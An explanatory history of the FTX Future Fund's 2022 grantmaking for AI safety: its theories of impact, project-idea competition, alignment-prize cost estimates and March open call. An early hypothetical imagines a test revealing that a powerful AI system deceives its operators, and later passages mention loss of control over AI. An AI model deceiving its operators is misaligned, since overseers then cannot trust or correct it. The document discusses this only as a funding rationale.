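# The FTX Future Fund's AI grantmaking and the impact expectations it set in 2022

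## The Future Fund and AI safety funding at the start of 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that paid for projects aiming to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety research. It opened on 28 February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ended that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and chief executive. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. It also said a lot publicly about the projects it wanted, which showed applicants what kind of impact to promise.

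### Effective altruism, longtermism and theories of impact

The fund grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement had little money for some years. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, the philosopher Will MacAskill (2022) recalled a dozen people working in the basement of an estate agent's office in 2013. The Centre for Effective Altruism could pay its first staff only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings.

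Many in the movement came to hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy much more than the present generation. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* quotes a tweet in which Bankman-Fried wrote of "trillions of people who could live great lives" if today's adults left them a better world.

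Longtermists worry about advanced AI because they think it could cause such a catastrophe. AI safety is the field devoted to preventing one. One of its central problems is alignment. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder at the time, described alignment as the problem of creating AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still robustly try to do what the designers intended.

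Donors to AI safety have to choose grants before they know whether a catastrophe will happen, so they rely on a theory of impact, a step-by-step account of how a piece of work should lead to a good outcome. Suppose a grant pays a researcher to study how language models store facts, and the researcher finds a reliable way to detect when a model's answer contradicts its own stored information. An AI company adds this test to its pre-release checks, uses it to discover that a powerful system deceives its operators, and holds the system back, which slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe.

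Each step can fail. If the research, the company's adoption of it and the final detection each have a 50% chance of success given the step before, all three succeed one time in eight. That figure doesn't account for whether a dangerous system would have appeared at all. An applicant who describes these steps to a funder is telling an impact story, and the funder has to judge it mostly on how it is told.

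*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff, explains why it is hard to judge whether grants in this field work. Human extinction would happen once and leave nobody to learn from it, and if it never happens, no one can say which grant helped. Environmental donors can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but AI risk funders have to rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicators depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop.

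Effective altruists also apply a counterfactual test, asking what would have happened without the grant. If ten other teams are pursuing the same idea, one team's discovery may have changed very little. Campos and Schiff illustrate the difficulty of applying this test with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT. Critics and defenders gave coherent accounts of the grant but disagreed even on whether it did good or harm. Critics held that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's safety work.

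Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the field, saw this as a general problem. He wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* that unwanted side effects could spoil the expected value of nearly any longtermist project, because such projects often aim at effects "multiple causal steps down the road".

### Who paid for AI safety before 2022

The AI safety field began with small institutes and few donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but its focus shifted to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005. Larger sums came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with those dangers. Open Philanthropy started an AI programme in 2016.

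Open Philanthropy, which has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, gave away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By Campos and Schiff's count, its AI safety grants had reached $330 million by 2023. It also funded other causes, including global health, and Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* put its recommended grants for 2021 at over $400 million across all causes.

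*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a usable estimate of the whole movement's spending on AI. Todd put it at about $40 million in 2019, a tenth of the $416 million that the movement gave to all causes. Global health received $185 million. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because it often books a multi-year grant in the first year, and added a guess of $30 million a year for all other donors to longtermist causes and to building the movement. He called the figures extremely rough. Leaders of the movement at a 2020 meeting thought AI should get 28% of its money and labour combined, compared with the 13% that Todd guessed it was getting.

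Two smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn, mattered to individual researchers and new groups. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from large and small donors. Its *May 2021* (2021) describes a round of 27 grants worth $1.65 million, or about $61,000 each. The fund expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021, up from $1.4 million in 2020. *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* reports $4.3 million of grants for 2020, and his grants rose to $22 million in 2021. Both funders also supported causes besides AI. Some of Tallinn's money went to the Long-Term Future Fund, so adding the totals would count some dollars twice.

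Most of Tallinn's 2020 grants passed through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of recommenders to evaluate applicants. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz described serving on the panel for a 2021 round that allocated $9.6 million. He came away worried about effective altruism as a whole, which he thought was producing an "increasingly Goodharted and inherently political and insider-biased system". "Goodharted" refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. In grantmaking, the measure is whatever persuades the funder.

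Funders told applicants what persuaded them. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment research, which offered up to $1 million over two years, opened with the funder's view of the danger, written by Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal. They thought researchers would do better work if they understood that view and why the listed research directions might reduce the risk. That was a sensible aim, but it also gave every applicant the first half of an argument for their project's impact.

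### Why money seemed more plentiful than projects

By mid-2021, donors had committed far more money to effective altruism than the movement was spending. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimated these commitments at about $46 billion, including $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from Bankman-Fried and colleagues at FTX. Donors were giving about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. In a 2020 discussion among the movement's leaders, the median view was that donors should give 3% a year, or almost $1.4 billion of the $46 billion.

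Todd called the gap a "funding overhang" and used invented round numbers to show how it grows. In his example, a movement in 2015 has $10 billion and 2,500 people, and its donors employ 30% of them at $100,000 each, for a total of $75 million a year. The donors can safely draw 2% of their capital each year, or $200 million, which leaves a surplus of $125 million. By 2021, the movement has $50 billion and 7,500 people. Wages rise to $225 million, available income to $1 billion, and the surplus to $775 million.

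Money alone could not close such a gap, because the movement lacked people who could think of large projects, run them, or judge them as grantmakers. Todd valued one more well-suited person in such a role above an extra $3 million a year in donations, and often above $10 million. The shortage was worse in AI safety than in some other causes. Biosecurity already had a conventional profession that could turn grants into work, whereas donors to AI safety had to build the profession first. Mowshowitz's experience on Tallinn's panel is consistent with this. He later wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that in 2021 he "did not see many great opportunities".

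The word "overhang" nevertheless misled some people. *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, a later post on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), objected that extra money had always been useful and that grants had never been easy to get. The standard a project had to meet to be worth the next dollar had changed. Much of the wealth was also hard to spend. 80,000 Hours warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash, and that its founders would push the price down if they tried to sell a large part of their shares.

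By May 2022, Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth had reached $24 billion, and the movement would have had to spend about $2 billion a year just to use up the returns on its capital. MacAskill, by then on the Future Fund's team, expected this to be very hard in AI risk, where few organisations could make good use of such sums. He thought donors should now care less about the good done per dollar and more about how many dollars a project could absorb. A project that does ten units of good per dollar but can use only $1 million achieves less in total than one that does two units per dollar and can use $100 million. He also wanted less desk research on small and medium-sized grants and more testing of ideas in practice.

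This reasoning depends on the overhang being real. If the $100 million has a better use elsewhere, now or later, the larger project loses its advantage. Todd had pointed out that donors could invest unspent money and give it away in future years. MacAskill's answer was that even donors who preferred to wait should give much more than they were giving, and that they could build the capacity to spend without having to use it. He was more concerned that plentiful funding might lead people to believe whatever would help them get funded.

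### The fund's donors, team and plan

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund*, promised at least $100 million in grants and investments that year and said the fund could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried and three others made major contributions to the foundation behind the fund, and all four fortunes depended on FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried had also founded. The other three were Caroline Ellison, Alameda's co-chief executive; Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

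The team at launch had four members: Beckstead (chief executive), Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit joined later. *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's economics blog Marginal Revolution, named Aschenbrenner as a driving force behind the project.

Even the minimum was large for the field. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, a set of rough estimates by Rhys Lindmark from the weeks after the launch, put Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving at around $100 million a year, which the new fund would match immediately. That was two and a half times what the whole movement had spent on AI risk in 2019, though the fund meant to divide it among AI, pandemics, institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Beckstead told a commenter that the staff disagreed about how to rank these priorities,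 but that their interest in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological threats was "more robust" than their interest in economic growth.

The fund was most interested in what it called massively scalable projects, which could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. It published a list of project ideas alongside the announcement and was willing to fund companies as well as charities.

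One reader of the announcement asked what the fund added, since Open Philanthropy already worked on many of the same problems and seemed to the reader to have more money than projects to fund. Beckstead accepted most of this, writing that the fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that "our background worldview is very similar". He hoped that new ways of finding projects would lead to some that would not otherwise have existed, and he agreed with another commenter that having more grantmakers would probably help too.

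An applicant with an unusual theory of how AI might go wrong now had a second large funder to approach, but the Future Fund's outlook was much like Open Philanthropy's. Beckstead had even co-written the account of AI risk in Open Philanthropy's call the year before. The fund would have to rely on the people its new methods brought in for a wider range of judgements.

Those methods were the main business of 2022. Beckstead and colleagues gave as their primary goal "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models", and they had four models in mind:

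- **Open applications.** The fund would describe a broad range of projects it wanted and invite anyone to apply for money.
- **Regranting.** It would give budgets to independent grantmakers, who might know of people and projects that the staff had missed.
- **Prizes.** It would offer large rewards for work it wanted to see. The staff hoped to start these later in the year and had thought them through least.
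- **Recruiting founders.** It would look for people to launch particular projects, perhaps through workshops, head-hunting or incubating the projects itself. The team thought this could well become its main focus.

The first two began on launch day. The team started with decentralised methods because they were quick to test and, if they worked, would produce a lot for little staff time. Outsiders might also notice things the staff missed. MacAskill later said that a major reason for regranting was to spread decisions among more people. He offered this as a partial remedy for his worry about money shaping belief, because someone with an unorthodox idea could now try several funders with different views.

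The fund had no programme officers, the specialists who run a single cause area at a foundation such as Open Philanthropy. Beckstead and his colleagues wanted to learn how many good ideas there were in each area before choosing where to specialise, so a team of four generalists read proposals on subjects from AI alignment to economic growth.

The team called a test decisive if it would settle what to do next. They would continue or expand the funding models that worked, and if the decentralised ones failed, they would probably turn to projects led by the funder. The announcement did not set a measure of success for any of the four models. The team expected to end the year with "a strong sense" of how well each had worked. For AI safety, this meant judging grants within months when their intended effects were years or decades away.

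## The project ideas published in February and March 2022

On launch day, the fund described its areas of interest on its website and listed projects it hoped someone would start. CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site, counted more than 37 of them. Some were very ambitious, such as addressing "demographic decline" and developing alternative voting systems. Applicants could offer to run one of these projects or propose their own.

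### The areas of interest and the case for AI

BitDegree's *FTX announced 1 billion future fund for startup projects* lists the fund's ten areas of interest. Four were fairly close to the large-scale dangers that longtermists worry about: artificial intelligence, biorisk and recovery from catastrophe, great power relations, and space governance. The other six were broader: economic growth, effective altruism, epistemic institutions (the bodies that help a society work out what is true), values and reflective processes, "empowering exceptional people" and "research that can help us improve".

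The fund was willing to support individuals as well as organisations. Its areas-of-interest page discussed freeing talented people from their usual jobs or studies to work on long-term problems, and the fund suggested fellowships, teaching buyouts and higher pay as ways to do this. A reader of the launch post by Beckstead and colleagues quoted the passage about freeing talented people and asked whether an individual could apply directly. Beckstead said yes.

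The staff expected AI to matter more than anything else on the list. The Future Fund called it "the development most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century" when announcing a prize on AI forecasts that September. The staff thought advanced AI could help with poverty, animal suffering, disease and early death, but they also saw two dangers. One was loss of control, in which people can no longer correct AI systems that pursue unintended goals. At worst, humanity would die out or lose most of its future potential. The other was concentration of power, in which a company, government or small group with a lead in advanced AI gains lasting power over everyone else.

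These dangers call for different work. A method that makes an AI system reliably follow its operator's instructions would reduce the risk of losing control. But it would do nothing to stop the operator from seizing power, and might even make that easier, because an obedient system would be more useful in a coup. Two applicants could each make a good case for addressing a different danger, and their projects might work against each other.

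### How each entry was built

The fund also opened a competition for new ideas on the same day. The Future Fund (2022) asked all entrants, including those with AI ideas, to copy the format of the existing list, and gave them its entry on pandemics, "Early detection center", as a model.

The entry has four sentences. The first states the problem, which is that people find out about new pathogens only after they have spread widely, as happened with Covid-19. The second says that solving this would give people more time to respond. The third explains that present efforts fall short because existing systems look almost exclusively for pathogens that scientists already know. The last begins "We'd like to see" and describes a system that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and scan all the genetic material in them for anything dangerous.

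This is a small theory of impact. An applicant who wanted to build the system could keep the first three sentences and change "We'd like to see" to "We will build". The fund had already accepted that the problem was important and neglected, so the applicant mainly had to show that they could do the work. This saved time on both sides and made it easier for a specialist who knew a lot about wastewater but little about longtermism to apply for funding.

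The entry leaves out the harder parts of the argument: how many days of warning the system would give, what governments would do with them, how much the system would cost, and what result would show that it had failed. The builders of a detection system could answer some of these questions by testing it on harmless samples. AI safety researchers usually could not test their arguments this way, because the last steps depended on AI systems that did not exist yet.

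Entrants could add more explanation if they thought the case for their idea would "not be obvious to us on its face". This was a sensible way to keep entries short, but it meant that someone with an unusual view of AI risk had to do much more work for the same $5,000 than someone whose idea was close to what the staff already believed.

### Prizes for alignment problems, and the demand for scale

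One of the fund's AI ideas was to offer prizes for solving alignment problems. A study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, preserves three of the problems that the fund thought worth a prize:

- Reverse engineer "100% of a neural network the size of GoogLeNet". GoogLeNet is an image-recognition network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It has several million adjustable numbers, called weights, and a solver would have to explain how all of them work together to produce the network's answers.
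- Solve the problem in "Redwood Research's current project". Redwood, an alignment research group, was trying to train a language model so thoroughly that it would never write a passage in which someone got injured. Paid workers searched for prompts that made the model fail, and the researchers used those failures to improve it.
- Make image-recognition systems almost perfectly robust to adversarial examples without lowering their average performance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a system give the wrong answer.

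The image-recognition problem suits a prize best, because judges could run the system on a large set of altered images and count its errors, though they would still have to decide which alterations were fair. The GoogLeNet problem would be much harder to judge, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a complete explanation of a network. Even then, a clever entrant might satisfy that definition without helping anyone understand the network better.

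A prize suited the fund's interest in massively scalable projects because a funder can make a prize ten times larger without hiring anyone. Little else in AI safety could grow that way. A single AI project costing $50 million a year would have exceeded the effective altruism movement's entire funding for AI work in 2019.

On its application form, the fund asked every applicant how many dollars a year the project could "plausibly productively use at maximum scale". One reader of the launch post couldn't tell whether this meant the project's revenue, the grants it could absorb, or the value of its benefits to society. These figures could differ enormously for the same project, so an applicant who reported the social benefits would look far more scalable than one who reported a budget.

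The question was reasonable for a fund that might spend $1 billion in a year, but it added steps to the argument for a project's impact. To justify a $100,000 grant to teach a course on alignment, a researcher has to argue that a few of the students will go on to do useful work. To call the course massively scalable, the researcher also has to argue that a version costing a thousand times as much would find enough able students, enough teachers and enough jobs for the graduates. Running the small course would test whether students benefit from it, but would reveal very little about shortages of teachers or jobs, which appear only as the course grows.

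### The competition and its winners

Entrants had one week, until 7 March, to submit ideas. The Future Fund promised $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to add to its website, and more in exceptional cases. The fund wanted good ideas, and it also saw the competition as an experiment with prizes.

In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022), Beckstead reported close to 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as the staff had expected. The announcement drew more than twice as many comments as any other post in the EA Forum's history. Six ideas won $5,000 each, and fifteen others won honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The writer Fin Moorhouse also received $5,000 for a list of projects aimed at effective altruists. The prizes totaled about $50,000, or roughly $50 per submission.

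Three of the six winning ideas were about AI. The others were an institute to support independent researchers, a translation service for effective altruist writing, and emergency rules that would let drug regulators act faster in a biological catastrophe.

Elizabeth Barnes won with a proposal for a company that would supply high-quality human data to alignment researchers. Many plans for aligning AI rely on people making difficult judgements, such as whether a criticism of an argument is good, or how to break a hard question into easier ones. Researchers then train or test AI systems on these judgements. Barnes wrote that some alignment teams were managing their own contractors because existing data companies didn't fully meet their needs. A better supplier would free up their time and let them test ideas faster. It would also be ready to produce a lot of reliable data at "crunch time", a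 critical period in AI development when safety teams might need it urgently.

Marc-Everin Carauleanu won with a similar idea, an organisation that would provide training data for any promising alignment proposal. He hoped that its datasets could do for alignment what ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, had done for computer vision. He also pointed out that the work fitted "Measuring and forecasting risks", a research direction named by Open Philanthropy, whose views were similar to the Future Fund's. Beckstead planned to put either one of the two data ideas or a mixture of both on the website.

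Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, proposed stories, as detailed and realistic as possible, about how the present might turn into the future. The writers would assume that current trends in technology continue and would show several new technologies existing together in a world economy. Xu thought such stories might help people feel, and not only understand abstractly, that this could be the most important century in history. The short theory of impact has a large gap, because the entry doesn't explain who the readers would be or what useful things they might do once they felt the century's importance.

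Some of the $1,000 awards also went to AI ideas. Rumtin Sepasspour suggested paying and legally protecting whistleblowers, such as employees of a company building very advanced AI without safety measures. Toby Shevlane wanted tools that would let outside researchers study a powerful model without being able to misuse or leak it. Another entrant proposed an organisation to defend the interests of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be capable of suffering.

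### What the staff learned from a thousand ideas

Beckstead was happy with the excitement the competition created, but less impressed by the ideas. No entry seemed exceptional enough to earn more than $5,000. The staff already knew most of the ideas they liked. These helped mainly by reminding them of a project they had forgotten or by explaining one clearly. Beckstead found this "somewhat surprising".

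The result was disappointing for a fund that had hoped outsiders would notice things its staff had missed. Perhaps there were few good new ideas to find. The competition was also a poor way to look for them, since it ran for only a week, was announced on a forum where many readers shared the fund's outlook, and rewarded ideas that the staff could appreciate from a paragraph. Nobody can tell from the results alone how much each explanation matters.

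Greg Colbourn, a forum member, compared the staff's awards with readers' votes. He found that none of the winning ideas was among the 75 highest-rated public entries, but eight of the nine publicly posted honourable mentions were. Half of the winning ideas had been submitted privately. Colbourn warned that earlier entries had more time to collect votes, which makes the comparison less informative.

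Beckstead also explained that the staff found a specific approach to a problem more useful than a general suggestion that someone should research it. They wanted a clear reason why the market had not already provided the service, because many entrants had proposed versions of ordinary services for effective altruists. They were also keen on projects that worked directly on the world's problems instead of promoting effective altruism or longtermism.

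This was good advice, although an applicant could follow it without improving the project. Replacing "research on AI deception" with a named method and a list of experiments gives the fund more to check, but the method may still have the same small chance of working. The market failure test is harder to satisfy through wording alone, because it depends on a fact that someone can investigate.

Many entrants responded to the fund's interest in scale. One suggested small offices for effective altruists in cities such as Boston and New York. Ryan Carey replied with "a more ambitious version", with standard offices in up to 100 towns and cities, and another reply proposed founding a city with its own school and restaurant. The fund gave Carey's plan a $1,000 award. Sebastian Schwiecker, who had set up a similar office in Berlin, then wrote that its 200 square metres were not yet full, and guessed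 that fewer than ten cities worldwide needed a bigger one. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that offices were easy to rent but people who could run them well were in short supply. Carey replied that the number of places with such people was growing quickly.

Rory Fenton's idea for a global campaign against lead poisoning also began from a large budget. According to Fenton's entry, lead exposure kills over a million people a year. A reader pointed out that a charity called LEEP was already working on the problem. LEEP had three full-time staff, and Fenton replied that he had in mind a campaign costing about $100 million a year. He added that he had "not at all thought through the implementation side of things". That was reasonable for a competition that asked only for ideas, but a project of that size would most likely fail in implementation.

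Some entrants did give numbers. One wanted to offer up to 30 books on effective altruism and related subjects to each of about 10,000 libraries. The entrant assumed that each new contributor to effective altruism was worth $200,000, that a book cost $20, and that one person a year would read each copy. On these figures, a book pays for itself within a year if one reader in 10,000 becomes a contributor. The entrant concluded that the benefits would far exceed the cost, but never estimated how many readers would become contributors, which the conclusion depends on. A commenter suggested asking libraries how often people borrowed such books, which would at least have tested the assumption about readers.

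One commenter on the awards asked how much vetting the ideas on the fund's list had received, and whether they were likely to be among the best 100 longtermist projects or merely the best 10,000. He ran a team that researched charity ideas at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps start new charities, and guessed that the ideas were in the top 2,500. He rated the listed idea of strengthening the Bioweapons Convention more highly than alternative voting systems, since he thought voting was only about 1% of how a society makes policy decisions. Another commenter, Linch, replied that the very best ideas might all look alike, such as ten nearly identical alignment proposals, and that a useful list would include more variety than a strict ranking.

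Early in the competition, readers' favourite entry was Pablo's proposal to evaluate past grants. Pablo wrote that effective altruist funders gave over $100 million a year to longtermist causes but spent very little on finding out which of their decisions had turned out well. He wanted the evaluators to cover the Future Fund and its regrantors too, which would have let the fund compare impact stories with what happened later. The fund awarded the idea $1,000.

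### Testing the human-data idea

Two recent graduates checked one of the winning ideas, the human-data proposal, before anyone spent much money on it. An informal process for matching co-founders had chosen them as the pair to explore it. In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, L Rudolf L and Putz (2022) described spending about half of that summer on the proposal.

They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom needed human data for their work. They first asked about the biggest problems in each researcher's work, without mentioning data, and then asked what the researcher had done about data in the past. They avoided asking whether a new company sounded useful, because people often praise an idea in the abstract and then don't pay for it.

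The researchers did lose a lot of time getting human data, but L Rudolf L and Putz concluded that this was largely because working with people is slow and messy, which a new company could not change. Surge AI already offered a good service, and many AI companies had their own data teams or were building them. Someone at Redwood thought a newcomer could do better than Surge and create significant value, but warned that it would not be easy. The two founders found no group of alignment researchers with a pressing unmet need and dropped the idea.

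This problem was implicit in Barnes's entry, where she predicted that AI companies would pay more for good data as their models grew. If so, other businesses would have a strong reason to supply it, and the case for a special company would weaken over time.

The founders worried about creating a charity that survived in an "undead state". A business with no willing customers runs out of money, but a charity can continue for years if its donors still believe in its theory of impact. The founders also doubted the argument about crunch time, because nobody knew what data researchers would need in an emergency. The organisation would also get little feedback while it waited for one.

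Fifteen interviews can't prove that a better data company would have failed, and the founders still thought the fund had been right to suggest the idea. But their investigation was an inexpensive and effective test of the idea's weakest step. The fund was willing to change its list in response to evidence like this. In a reply that autumn, which appears in *All of Nick_Beckstead's Comments + Replies*, Beckstead thanked someone for a post and said the fund had removed a project from its page. The timing fits the human-data idea, but the reply doesn't name the project.

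### The case for a billion-dollar alignment prize

The Rethink Priorities study of alignment prizes illustrates how one could argue for the impact of a project at the scale the fund preferred. A junior researcher spent about 16 hours on the study in early autumn 2022 to help a team decide whether to start an organisation that would run a very large prize. He had no experience with prizes and warned readers to expect mistakes.

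He thought the main obstacle to the prize was the lack of a suitable question. He used $1 billion as the upper bound because the Future Fund was discussing prizes of roughly that size. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had mentioned the same figure, but mostly as a placeholder to show that the idea could absorb a lot of money. Nobody had started with an alignment problem and worked out that solving it was worth $1 billion.

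He measured the benefit in extra hours of AI safety research. He first estimated that people had done about 1,560 full-time years of AI safety work since 2000. At 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, that is about 3.1 million hours.

He based his estimate of the prize's likely effect on the Millennium Prizes, which have offered $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems since 2000. One of them, the P versus NP problem, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Superlinear, a prize platform, had estimated that people had spent a million hours on it. He multiplied that by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years, then guessed that a well-run alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. Dividing $1 billion by 175,000 gives about $5,700 an hour.

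He also calculated a very successful case, which he gave a 5% chance, and the cost of a smaller prize:

| | Middle case | Very successful case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work attracted, compared with the Millennium Prizes | 1/40 | 1/4 |
| Research hours | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Increase over all past AI safety work | about 5% | about 50% |
| Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | about $5,700 | about $570 |
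| Cost per hour, $100 million prize attracting the same work | about $570 | about $57 |
| Cost per hour, $100 million prize attracting 80% of the work | about $710 | about $71 |

The arithmetic is right, but most of the inputs are guesses. The one-fortieth has no data behind it, and the author later agreed with a critic that the Millennium Prizes were a poor comparison. Those prizes have great prestige among mathematicians, who already form a clear group able to work on the problems. The estimate also attributes to the prize all the hours that mathematicians and computer scientists put into P versus NP, although they were working on it decades before anyone offered a prize and many would have continued without one.

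The author assumed that an hour of work on the prize would be about as valuable as an hour of earlier alignment research, which he admitted might be controversial. He hoped that a large prize would attract brilliant people from other fields. His colleague Marie Buhl doubted that money would motivate the best of them, since those with established computer science careers probably earned well already and would lose something by changing subjects. If most entrants were already alignment researchers, the prize would only move them from one problem to another.

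Cost per hour is also a strange way to judge a prize. If nobody solves the problem, the organisers keep the $1 billion and have spent money only on running the contest. If somebody does solve it, the value of the solution matters much more than the hours that went into it. The author saw part of this. He wrote that if researchers chose a question worth a billion dollars and someone answered it, the price would be worth paying "by assumption", but he still needed to find out whether such a question existed.

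The author worried that even an unclaimed prize could do harm, because a vague or frivolous contest would damage the reputation of alignment research and entrants might make AI more capable without making it safer. He wanted the organisers to wait for a question that nearly all alignment researchers accepted and that a strong sceptic had tried to find flaws in. He was "mildly excited" about the project if someone did it especially well, and thought the prize should probably be $10 million to $100 million instead of $1 billion.

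He also raised the possibility that very large salaries for alignment researchers would work better. At an illustrative cost of $200,000 per researcher per year, an hour of full-time work costs $100. A billion dollars would then buy 10 million hours, more than three times all the AI safety work in his estimate. But spending it would take 5,000 researcher-years of work, and the field had done only about 1,560 since 2000. A prize avoided this hiring problem, but it relied on enough capable people choosing to take part.

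## The open call of March 2022 and what applicants wrote

From 28 February to 21 March 2022, anyone could apply to the Future Fund for money. The fund received about 1,700 applications and funded 69. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that the plan for the call was to publish the fund's project ideas, make applying easy and spread the word on Twitter. The results were somewhat worse than they had expected, mainly because of who applied and what the applicants proposed.

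### The form and its terms

Applicants filled in a Google form. The Future Fund's *Application for Funding* has since closed, but applicants quoted several of its questions in comments under the launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund*. Besides the question about how much money the project could use each year at full scale, they mentioned two others:

- The fund asked, "what's the most impressive thing you've done?" One applicant wondered whether this covered only work on the proposed project, and Beckstead answered that it covered the person's entire career.
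- New organisations, especially those less than a year old, had to send a link to a one-minute video. The fund told them to follow the video guidelines of Y Combinator, a well-known investor in start-ups.

Investors ask such questions to judge founders, on the theory that a capable founder will fix a weak plan. The answers are much less useful for judging whether a project would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe.

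Applicants could ask for any amount and submit as many separate projects as they liked. The fund kept applications private and aimed to decide on most of them within 14 days. It warned that it usually wouldn't explain a rejection, because the team was small.

One reader, MatthiasSa, worried that short proposals, quick decisions and few staff might lead reviewers to rely on applicants' reputations. People at elite universities or well-known effective altruist organisations would then do better than their ideas deserved. He thought some of this bias might be rational, since a track record is informative, but that it would discourage newcomers and send money to institutions that already had plenty.

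Some large institutions also had difficulties, while a person who needed nobody's permission could apply in an evening. Universities often can't accept a grant until they have checked the donor's legal name and charitable status, and the fund capped the overhead they could charge at 10% of a project's direct costs. Staff at two University of California campuses were still asking for the foundation's paperwork in May and June.

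### How the fund chose 69 projects

Beckstead wrote in May, in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (2022), that two people had reviewed every application and that two or more subject experts had also read most of those that were funded. Two reviews for each of the 1,700 applications makes 3,400 reviews, which would take nearly 570 hours at ten minutes each, before any discussion of difficult cases. More than a dozen outside advisers, many of them at Open Philanthropy, helped the staff.

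The first reviewers scored each application out of ten. Beckstead and colleagues reported that 43% scored at least 4, which meant they had some plausibility, and that the fund paid for 9% of those. A fifth scored at least 6, which meant they deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund paid for 18% of those. These percentages give a rough picture of the whole selection:

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
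| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| At least 4 but below 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | under 1% |
| All | about 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

The published percentages are rounded, so the two small counts could each be off by several grants, but rounding doesn't change the main result. About 61 of the 69 funded projects came from the top fifth, and applicants in that group were roughly thirty times as likely to be funded as the rest. The first reading mattered a great deal, although four out of five applicants who did well in it got nothing.

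The scores can't show whether reviewers were responding to the quality of the projects or of the writing. Parker Whitfill, a commenter on the June update, suggested a way to find out how much good the money did. If a funder funds every project above a set score, the projects just above the line are nearly the same as those just below it, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The funder would have to examine the rejected projects too, a few years later. It would also need a firm cut-off, and the fund had turned down about 280 applications that scored 6 or more.

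The 69 grants came to about $27 million in the detailed figures and about $26 million in the summary, averaging a little under $400,000. Fourteen grants of at least $500,000 accounted for more than half of the money. AI received 15 grants worth about $5 million, while biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received 16 grants worth $12 million.

The largest AI grant the fund described gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, for research on alignment theory with students and collaborators. The other fourteen averaged about $250,000. Beckstead and colleagues singled out Levine's application as a notable AI project that they might not otherwise have considered. The call brought in such projects in biosecurity, as they had expected, but fewer than they had expected in other areas.

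Beckstead told a forum member that the staff tended to make rough cost-effectiveness estimates when they disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all, which was a minority of decisions. More often they considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how quickly the applicant's budget could reasonably grow.

Beckstead also kept some standard numbers in mind, such as the size of each existential risk and how much anyone could reduce it. His views on the risks were close to those in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, but the fund had not standardised its numbers or explained them carefully. Anyone who thought other risks were greater therefore had to argue against figures the fund had never published.

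### What the staff found in the applications

Most applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and the staff could reject them quickly. The staff spent much of their time on borderline cases. The process took about twice as long as they had hoped.

Beckstead and colleagues also wrote that many applications "seemed relatively shoehorned into our areas of interest". This is the most direct evidence that applicants changed their impact stories to suit the fund. The founders of a video-calling company, say, could apply under great power relations by arguing that their software improves international cooperation and so lowers the risk of war. They could do this without saying anything false or changing the software.

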